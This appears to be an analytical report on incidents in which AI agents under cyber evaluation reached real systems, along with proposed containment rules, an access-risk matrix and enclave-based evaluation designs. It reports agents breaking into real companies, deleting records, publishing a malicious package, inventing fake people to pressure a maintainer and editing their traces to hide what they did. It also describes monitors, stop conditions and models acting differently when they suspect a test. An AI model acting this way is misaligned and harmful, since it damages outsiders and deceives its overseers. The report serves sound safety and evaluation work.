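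The prompts made this mistake easier to make. Claude was told in Anthropic's prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, so anything it could reach looked like part of the exercise. The prompts also set no limits on where it could search, and giving an agent the right address doesn't rule out other addresses.

### Which disclosures trace back to Irregular

Between July and September, four developers disclosed that their models had got into real systems during tests. At least three of the developers had been using Irregular's environment.

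| Disclosure | What the agents did | Irregular's environment? | Name clash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after failing to abort its task | Yes | Unclear |
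| OpenAI | Broke into a real website and used credentials it found | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Broke into another company's systems | Yes | Probably |
| Google | Broke into companies' systems | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. The blog onyxdigital reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and that Irregular called it the same issue Anthropic had disclosed. EDRM (2026), a legal-technology group, also links the disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to Irregular.

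It is less clear whether Google's case came from Irregular's tests. The Indian Express reported it in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Irregular had published its account by mid-August, after waiting for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, which suggests that Google's case had a different origin. But Irregular was still auditing its records at the time and could have found more cases later.

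Irregular writes that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says the three incidents it disclosed in July each involved a different scenario. Irregular probably means the name clash, which it discusses at length. In the Mythos 5 and research-model cases, the agents had no misleading company name to follow, and the open connection alone was enough to cause the incidents. A better name check would therefore have prevented only some of the incidents.

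There were also fewer victims than disclosures. Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain, so several developers' models apparently attacked one little-known website.

### What the agents did, and who noticed

The Opus 4.7 runs did the most serious damage Anthropic had identified by July. The agents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic added in its September assessment that they had deleted records.

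Mythos 5 found setup instructions in the fictional environment that mentioned a software package that didn't exist, and published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an email address to register there. It tried to find money for a phone number to sign up for email, but eventually found a provider that didn't require a number. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get into its database.

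Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching could have had hours to intervene. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open until Anthropic searched its transcripts in July, and the two victims Anthropic had contacted by the end of that month hadn't noticed anything.

Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot because they were rare, usually happened hundreds of turns into a simulation, and looked much like the attacks the agents were supposed to carry out. That makes them hard to catch by reading the agents' commands, but it is less of an excuse for missing the open connection, which Irregular could have tested without reading any commands.

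### AISI's agents and the software maintainer

AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. The prompt had no instructions about what the agents could do on the open internet.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their 44 runs.

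Most of the actions were part of one long attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The Mythos 5 agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. According to iTnews, two of the developers it targeted had no connection to the exercise, and the agent picked them because of coincidental matches in keywords and domain records.

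GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. It also made a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet and loaded it with attack code for software on the simulated network. This didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

In both cases, the outcome depended more on the precautions of the people and companies affected than on the evaluator's. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it gives much of the credit to careful people outside the test. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. The Mythos 5 agent in Irregular's environment succeeded partly because its package reached systems that installed it automatically.

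AISI found its problem relatively quickly, three days after the out-of-scope activity began. Traffic passing through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, alerted its security team, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. If the agent had used an ordinary connection instead, this general monitoring might have missed the activity for longer.

EDRM rightly distinguishes acting out of scope from escaping a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox before attacking Hugging Face. The agents in the Irregular and AISI cases didn't need to escape because they could already reach outside systems.

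### The attempts on Epoch AI's website

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, says that during the October evaluation, agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. This seems to have done much less damage than the incidents in Irregular's environment. The impersonation is more worrying if the agents did it on their own initiative than if a tester asked them to deceive someone.

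The events came after AISI, Irregular and Anthropic had all announced stricter precautions for cyber tests. In alignment evaluations, evaluators often give an agent a chance to misbehave and watch what it does. If the agent can reach real websites, these tests need containment for the same reason hacking tests do. But an evaluator studying a model's general conduct might not have thought the precautions for cyber tests applied.

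### How often to expect an incident

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. That sounds reassuring until one considers how many simulations an evaluator runs. At that ceiling, and if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 runs is

$$1-0.9999^{5{,}000} \approx 0.39.$$

A single round of testing has up to a 39 percent chance of causing at least one incident. Over ten such rounds, the chance is up to 99 percent.

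In AISI's test, agents took out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of about 8 percent and roughly 800 times Irregular's ceiling. At AISI's rate, about 410 of 5,000 runs would include out-of-scope actions, and there would be a 57 percent chance of at least one such run in ten.

The two rates measure somewhat different things. AISI ran one difficult exercise with open internet access and counted fairly minor actions, such as registering accounts with outside services. Irregular counted incidents across a much larger set of simulations. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online. Neither rate is a sound basis for predicting the next test's, but AISI's shows how far the risk can rise under particular conditions.

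Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This estimate is consistent with Irregular's ceiling, although the search missed some transcripts.

A small trial is unlikely to reveal incidents this rare. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, a trial of 100 runs has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing. An evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. It makes far more sense to check directly for the cause, a test environment that isn't isolated, by running a short program inside it that tries to contact an outside server.

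### Set-up or misalignment?

The organisations involved disagree about how much these incidents reveal about the models. Irregular mostly blames the internet controls. It argues that the real domain was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have exploited it, and that the incident therefore shows nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour.

Irregular is probably right about capabilities, since the agents used basic techniques. Its argument is weaker for behaviour, because how easy a target is to break into doesn't determine whether an agent should try. Anthropic's models also differed in how they responded to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and kept attacking, while the internal research model stopped.

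In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but by September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. It found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. The later conclusion is more credible because blaming the test set-up would have been more convenient for Anthropic.

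The company's evidence includes experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident after changing the information available to it. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it didn't have permission. The research model had stopped by itself in the real incident but continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped only by chance.

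These results suggest that clearer instructions would have helped Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5. They also suggest that the false statement that there was no internet access was not the only cause. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The AISI case is a useful comparison because the evaluator and the instructions were different. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and they still targeted outsiders. AISI says its faulty prompts don't fully explain this, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

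The difference between models in AISI's test also suggests that the set-up wasn't the only cause. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally likely to overstep, there would have been about a 2 percent chance that at least nine of the ten affected runs were Mythos 5's. This isn't strong evidence by itself, because the calculation treats the runs as independent, which they weren't, and because the faulty prompts may not have affected both models equally.

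### The October assessments

Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of the AISI incident on 23 October. Anthropic's first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), had called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) looked more closely at the model. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), and also found severe overreach, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

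What the agent believed matters because some exercises normally involve lying to invented characters in a simulation, but not to real maintainers. In August, AISI couldn't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

AISI's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

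This undermines the defence that the agent didn't know. If an agent can give the right answer when asked but attacks anyway, better information alone won't fix the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. Otherwise, an evaluator might dismiss behaviour that later harms someone.

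But AISI doesn't think alignment makes containment less important, because a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026). Its analysis of the model is therefore consistent with its earlier admission that its own choices contributed.

It is less clear how much newer models have improved. In September, Anthropic recreated a hacking test that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.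 If detecting tests explains the improvement, it might disappear when an agent acts in the real world.

Outside review should help settle some of this. Anthropic has an agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents in Irregular's environment, and AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR review its case. METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report is separate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the report, so it isn't an independent finding about any of these incidents.

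### Rules for containing cyber tests

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It resumed them with new rules for evaluators, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI, Irregular and OpenAI have announced overlapping changes. Most of these changes make a test safer but less like a real attack, and the amount of realism lost varies a lot.

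**Internet access.** Anthropic's default is now an isolated environment that can connect only to the model, with the access keys stored outside it. Evaluators should verify this setup before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted scope. AISI now also requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer controls over what its agents can reach.

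This change would reduce realism the most. Real attackers look things up, download tools and rent servers, so a model tested offline may look less dangerous than it is. But AISI mainly wanted its agents to download tools, and it could provide many of those in advance. It could also allow downloads from approved websites while blocking uploads, new accounts and messages. A list of approved websites wouldn't be enough on its own, because AISI's agent submitted its malicious code on GitHub, which is also a normal place to get tools.

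Even a closed environment may have flaws. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to have the model try to escape before the real test, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model escapes, it should stop and report it. This check makes the test only slightly less realistic but takes a lot of time, which could be a problem for an evaluator with a 48-hour deadline.

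A monitor follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. Anthropic has tested its new blocking monitors on its earlier incidents and says they reliably catch the behaviour, though new incidents may look different.

A monitor can also stop a legitimate run by mistake. If it wrongly stopped 1 percent of runs, an evaluator would lose 50 out of 5,000. At Irregular's ceiling, the same 5,000 runs would produce at most half an incident on average. Losing 50 runs is tolerable if they are a random sample, but if the monitor tends to stop the most inventive attacks, the evaluator would underestimate the model's abilities. A person should review the stopped runs before the evaluator counts them as failures.

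**Solvable tasks.** Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that a task has a solution in principle, and AISI is adding checks that agents can solve its tasks by the intended route. The simplest check is to run a known solution in the exact environment the agent will use. This would also catch a target that has gone offline. The drawback, as with ExploitGym, is that evaluators may have to leave out valuable problems that no model has solved yet. The AISI case also shows that agents can misbehave even when a task is solvable.

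Prompts should explicitly list the permitted targets, actions and networks. Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas a false claim gives the agent a reason to think that whatever it finds online is simulated.

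Real criminals don't have to respect such limits, so the limits make a test less realistic. The loss of realism is small when the test measures hacking skill and the permitted networks are large enough. It is greater when an alignment evaluation measures whether a model respects limits nobody has mentioned. The evaluator then has to leave some limits unstated and rely more on isolation.

A fictional company's name that is unused today may belong to someone next month, so Irregular recommends checking it before each run. This barely reduces the test's realism. An evaluator could go further and use internet domains that standards bodies have reserved for testing, which nobody can register, but the model would probably recognise them and infer that it was being tested. The evaluator could instead register the fictional company's domain, which would look more natural and cost little. An agent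 could still visit a site with a similar name, as one did in Irregular's test.

**Stop conditions.** The evaluator decides in advance what ends a run and what ends the whole evaluation. OpenAI is reviewing these rules for outside tests, along with how evaluators handle credentials and report incidents. If one agent attacks a real system, the evaluator should probably pause every similar run, as AISI did, because the other agents use the same model and often the same faulty set-up.

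Agents also need a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent that can quit may give up early and score below its real ability, but the evaluator can repeat the run or check whether the task was broken, which is much easier than undoing a break-in.

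## Matching controls to the depth of access

Isolating a test environment protects outsiders from an AI agent, but a developer also has to protect its model from the people testing it. The necessary precautions depend on what those testers can see and change. For instance, someone who can only send prompts can't plant a backdoor but could still collect dangerous answers. Hurel and colleagues compare the risks of different kinds of access in a table called the Access–Risk Matrix.

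### The Access–Risk Matrix

Each row of the matrix is a type of access and each column is a risk. A high rating means the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps noticeably but isn't a primary way to carry out the attack. A low rating means it helps only slightly or indirectly. A dash means the risk doesn't apply.

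| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals (read) | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals (write) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
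| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and systems | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Servers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Model manipulation means altering the model so that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The jailbreak column also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. The text of the RUSI report refers to six types of access in one place and seven in another, but the matrix has eight rows.

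Every type of access has at least one medium or high rating. Write access to the model's internals is the riskiest, with four high ratings out of seven, because it lets someone tamper with the model directly. Hurel and colleagues consider prompts and evaluation results the least risky overall. Configuration (system prompts and other settings) could arguably be grouped with them, since it has no high ratings.

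Adding up the ratings in a row would be a mistake, because they measure how much the access helps an attacker, not how bad the result would be. Accidental exposure gets the same high rating for evaluation results as for model internals, though leaked test scores would usually do far less damage than leaked weights.

The matrix also doesn't distinguish between versions of a model. Prompting the public version and prompting a helpful-only version fall in the same row, where the risk of a jailbreak is high and the risk of weaponisation is medium. Those ratings fit the public version, but a helpful-only model rarely refuses, and prompting it is the main way to get dangerous help from it. By the matrix's definitions, its weaponisation rating should probably be high.

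Hurel and colleagues developed the ratings with 39 experts, mostly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants came from AI developers, evaluators, government and civil society. The ratings are therefore informed opinions rather than measured frequencies, and the team wants to refine them with data from real evaluations.

Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much access outsiders get, but the results don't obviously favour the company. A main recommendation from Hurel and colleagues is that security concerns should not get in the way of evaluations that are critical to safety.

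The matrix covers only closed models, and only testing by companies and independent researchers. It leaves out government evaluators, although an institute such as AISI may get access that commercial testers can't.

### Controls and who is responsible for them

Hurel and colleagues also list controls for seven of the eight risks. Technical controls restrict what people can do, procedural controls govern how they work, and contractual controls set out what they have agreed to.

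| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs, enclaves, environments that block exports | Access only for the agreed test, reviewed session logs, staff screening, secure storage of transcripts | Protection of intellectual property, destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | Separated systems, privacy protection for data, an API limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Ban on distillation-style logging, non-compete terms |
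| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning, limited access to the parts of training that use human feedback | Coordinated disclosure, time limits | Responsible disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or task | Vetting, coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities | Deadline for telling the developer about dangerous capabilities, legal protection for good-faith research |
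| Accidental exposure | Enclaves, tools that detect data leaving, secure workspaces | Training, a plan for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents, joint security standards |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor authentication, security keys, least privilege | Training, monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches, security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry | Regular checks, a checklist for ending access | End dates, identification of dormant accounts |

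A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text that can help the developer recognise that text, for example in another company's training data. An enclave is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even an administrator can't read its contents.

The developer is responsible for all the technical controls and for the procedural controls against capability reconstruction. It shares responsibility for the rest with the evaluator, which has sole responsibility for none. This seems odd, because a developer can't check every day how an evaluator stores transcripts on its own computers. Shared responsibility also makes it easy for each side to assume that the other is handling a control. After the Mythos Preview breach, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic or its vendor should have checked the group's permissions. A contract could avoid this by making one party responsible for each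 control.

The table omits model manipulation, one of the risks for which write access is rated high. The most useful control is probably to give evaluators their own copy of the model and delete it after the test. Isolated fine-tuning, which the table lists under jailbreaks, would partly reduce the risk.

A developer that reviews session logs can see the test questions an evaluator wants to keep from it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, Google DeepMind doesn't log or keep outside testers' prompts or its models' responses. This protects the tests but prevents Google DeepMind from reviewing the prompts for misuse. A developer could still record how many requests each account makes and when, while the evaluator keeps the full transcripts.

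### A biological test, before and after fine-tuning access

Suppose five people from an independent organisation have two weeks to test a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. They put each of their 500 questions to the helpful-only version ten times and to the release version ten times. If each reply is 1,000 tokens long, the 10,000 replies come to about 40 MB of text.

Using these numbers, the developer could give five named people access to only those two versions, allow 20,000 replies so that they can repeat the whole test once, and have their credentials expire on day 14. These limits would make it hard to copy the model's abilities on a large scale, but they would do little to stop a team member from asking for help with a weapon, since a handful of answers might be enough. Vetting the five people and storing their transcripts securely matter more for that risk.

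After the first week, the team asks to fine-tune the model. The model did badly on questions about laboratory methods, and the team wants to know whether someone could fix that with a little extra training. Fine-tuning is a form of write access, so the risks in two rows of the matrix would now apply. Where the two rows have different ratings, the table below uses the higher one.

| Risk | Prompts only | With fine-tuning | Change in controls |
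|---|---|---|---|
| Model manipulation | – | High | Use a separate copy and delete it afterwards |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High | Approve the training data, and let fewer people prompt the fine-tuned model |
| Access persistence | Medium | High | Give fine-tuning its own end date, and check for leftover copies |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium | Agree what to do if the model gains an unexpected ability |
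| Model theft | Medium | Medium | Keep the fine-tuned weights on the developer's servers |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Require a security key to start a training run |
| Jailbreak | High | High | None, since the model has few refusals to bypass |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Low | None |

If the fine-tuning works, the team will have made a model that is better at dangerous biology than the one it was given. The developer could reduce this risk by doing the fine-tuning itself on the team's data and returning only the scores. The team then couldn't query the new model, but it would have to trust the developer to train the model properly, which a developer that wants a reassuring result has little reason to do.

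Fine-tuning also exposes the evaluators' secrets, because they have to upload training examples that may be hazardous or reveal how they test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues more broadly that people can't fully trust the independence or results of evaluators who lack adequate privacy. Much of the earlier research on access focused on the developer's security instead.

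### Studying a model's internals without holding its weights

Some questions are hard to answer even with fine-tuning. Each layer of a model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. An evaluator may want to record these to look for signs that the model detects it is being tested, or change them (called steering) to see how the model's behaviour changes.

Tlaie and Farrell's "de facto white-box" access would allow this kind of work without giving the evaluator a copy of the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes a design with enclaves, a standard interface for measurements, and a controlled exit for the results.

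Running software in enclaves is known as confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that even the operating system can't read an enclave's memory, and that the hardware switches off debugging features, so nobody can pause the program to look inside. Any measuring tool an evaluator needs therefore has to be part of the software from the start.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations that don't fully trust each other can share an enclave. If one adds the measuring tool and the controlled exit from the ICML design, an evaluation would go roughly like this:

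1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software, including the code that runs the model, the measuring tool and a filter for the results. Each side may hide parts of its code if an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out.
2. One side starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the hashes with a key based on secrets that the manufacturer built into it.
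3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. This check is called attestation. If anything differs, they send nothing.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the tests, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The enclave runs the tests, and the measuring tool records or changes the activations that the evaluator has permission to study.
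6. The filter releases only the kinds and amounts of results that both sides approved. The enclave then shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

The filter is essential because activations can reveal weights. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of activations $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get a new list, $y = Wx$. Suppose that $x$ contains $n$ numbers, and that an evaluator exports $n$ independent inputs together with their outputs. The evaluator can make the inputs the columns of a matrix $X$ and the outputs the columns of a matrix $Y$, and then solve for the weights:

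$$W = YX^{-1}.$$

In the smallest LLaMA model, $n$ is 4,096 for many of these matrices. The evaluator would need 4,096 pairs of lists, which the model produces while reading about 3,000 words. At two bytes per number, the pairs take up 67 MB. Rounding errors would make the result approximate, and the evaluator might need extra pairs to reduce the error. Even so, a limit of 1 GB a day would let out enough data to reconstruct about 15 such matrices daily.

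A filter that releases only one score per prompt is much safer. The score might be the estimated probability that the model has classified the prompt as a test. At four bytes per score, 10,000 prompts produce 40 KB, so an evaluator who secretly used every score to smuggle out weights would get at most one 25-millionth of a 1 TB model. But researchers often don't know which measurement they need until they have looked at the activations, so a filter this strict would suit a routine check better than an open-ended investigation.

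### What has been built

So far, trials have tested parts of this design separately. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial between AISI and Anthropic in 2024. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, used GPT-2, an open-source model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's own model, and the test used five rows of a biology dataset. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks in enclaves on Amazon's cloud and publishes signed results, so users can check that a model passed.

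In a 2026 trial, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain read the activations of a much larger open model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave spread over eight chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They have an interest in the result because their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave technology.

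The enclave made this kind of analysis 33 to 38 percent slower, compared with about 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use of a model. Normally, a graphics chip records the steps for producing a token and replays them with a single instruction. The tool that reads activations can't work during a replay, so the main processor has to send each step separately, and the enclave has to encrypt all that traffic.

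In one set of timings, an ordinary run without an enclave took 0.445 seconds. Reading the activations increased that to 1.567 seconds, and doing so in an enclave increased it to 2.168 seconds. Most of the delay therefore came from reading the activations rather than from using the enclave to keep the model secret. An evaluator with two weeks could probably accept a run that takes five times as long, especially for a few hundred prompts.

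In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The testers used unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had previously been given them. Staff from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditing organisation, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

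Trask and colleagues call the trial a world first but acknowledge its gaps. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran in the enclave, because adapting the model to use only open-source components was too much work. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider, but here that was Google, the company from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. AVERI knew about the problem with the code and accepted the arrangement, which was reasonable for a first trial. A regulator that distrusted the developer would need stronger guarantees.

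The Gemini trial tested only the model's answers, and the GLM-5.1 trial studied the internals of a model whose weights anyone can download. No published trial seems to have studied the internals of a closed model in this way. The ICML paper describes enclaves as ready for production, but its measuring interface is still an unbuilt, untested design.

Model size is another obstacle. The Gemini trial used one chip with 80 GB of memory, but the largest models need many chips connected by encrypted links. Trask and colleagues think computing costs are no longer the main bottleneck. In their experience, legal agreements and code reviews take more effort.

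### What could still leak

The value of an enclave depends on who runs it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers doesn't need an enclave to protect the weights, because it can give the evaluator a measuring tool through an ordinary API. In that case, the enclave mainly helps the evaluator by hiding the tests from the developer and proving which software ran. But if a cloud company or the evaluator runs the enclave, it may be the only thing that stops them from copying the weights.

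That would be a risky position for a developer whose opponents include governments. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, describes the technology as useful extra protection, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, also finds it unclear whether the security assumptions behind enclaves are acceptable. (TEE, for trusted execution environment, is the technical name for an enclave.)

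Trask and colleagues list several ways the protection could fail. If a chip's built-in secrets leak, nobody can rely on its signatures. A bug in any layer of the software could let data out, and the lowest layers are closed-source, so users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The cloud provider and the manufacturer could also collude to defeat the protection, though they would usually have little reason to.

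Even a perfect enclave can't make a dangerous answer safe. If the evaluators need to read a helpful-only model's answer about making a pathogen, the filter has to let it through, and they then have the same hazardous transcript they would have had without the enclave.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also contain models with hacking skills, because a model that altered its test environment would change the hash and halt everything. But they describe the chip as computing the hashes while the software loads, so the enclave would have to keep checking to detect later changes. Even then, it would still need ordinary network restrictions to stop the model from attacking anyone outside.

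### The dispute over deeper access

Developers don't generally deny that outside testing is useful, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes it as playing a critical role in safety. Their main worry is what deeper access would expose. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its classifiers learns how to get past its safeguards, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Evaluators also work for several developers and might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. McCann-Sayles and Verma add that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who may already be busy with a release.

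Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that shallow tests are becoming unreliable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing thoughts about being tested from the model's written reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. In another experiment, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An ordinary test of o3 might therefore find only about half of the covert behaviour that would occur if the model did not suspect a test.

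This experiment required more than the ability to send prompts, but it didn't require access to activations. The argument for giving evaluators that access is that models can notice a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations, it found unspoken signs that the model had noticed a test in 6.5 percent of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8 percent. Another Anthropic method, which translates activations into text, found unspoken signs 16 percent of the time. Both methods could be wrong about what the model "thinks". But when Anthropic suppressed the relevant activations in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which suggests that the awareness affected the models' behaviour.

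These discoveries show that an outsider who can only prompt a model can't check whether its developer has looked properly for such problems. Anthropic's own staff made the discoveries, though, so they don't show that a developer needs outsiders to find the problems. Apollo Research and AVERI evaluate and audit AI, so they would benefit from wider access, but that doesn't make the experimental results less convincing.

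Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This is a modest request, since the developer has already built the tools. But a developer could avoid giving outsiders deep access by never using it internally. Apollo Research also wants a fixed minimum, which would close that gap. The minimum would include access to the model's full reasoning, its activations, and versions with fewer safeguards, as well as the ability to fine-tune the model.

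Not every test needs all of that. The concern about hidden awareness applies mainly to tests of a model's intentions. For the biological test above, evaluators could probably answer most of their questions with a helpful-only model and fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 could suit a minor update, AL2 a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a much larger jump or a release decision that depends on the result.

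*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible. It also notes that existing infrastructure falls short of what is possible. While that gap remains, developers have good reason not to hand over weights, but much less reason to refuse an evaluator who wants to run an approved measurement on the developer's servers and take away 40 KB of scores.

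### What companies say they grant

Until 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute collected information about outside testing, partly by surveying the companies. The table shows the deepest and longest access that three of them reported giving any evaluator before release, so typical access may have been more limited.

| Company and model | Deepest access | Longest access | Use limits |
|---|---|---|---|
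| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Helpful-only or base model, with its written reasoning for evaluators who need it | 2 to 3 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model with its safety filters off | 2 to 3 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Helpful-only or base model | Not given | Higher than for customers, but capped |

A base model hasn't yet had the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. None of the three reported letting outsiders fine-tune a model or study its activations, so the access they offered to the model itself was AL1. The longest access lasted at most three weeks, or about 15 business days, whereas the longest evaluations in Charnock and colleagues' classification last more than 20. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic let at least one evaluator read the model's full reasoning.

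OpenAI gave AISI more information than the table shows, including the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the reasoning of its monitor models. But the outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after many OpenAI employees had started using the model, while Meta's outside tests finished before that stage. Timing matters as much as access if a test is partly meant to find out whether a model is safe for employees to use.
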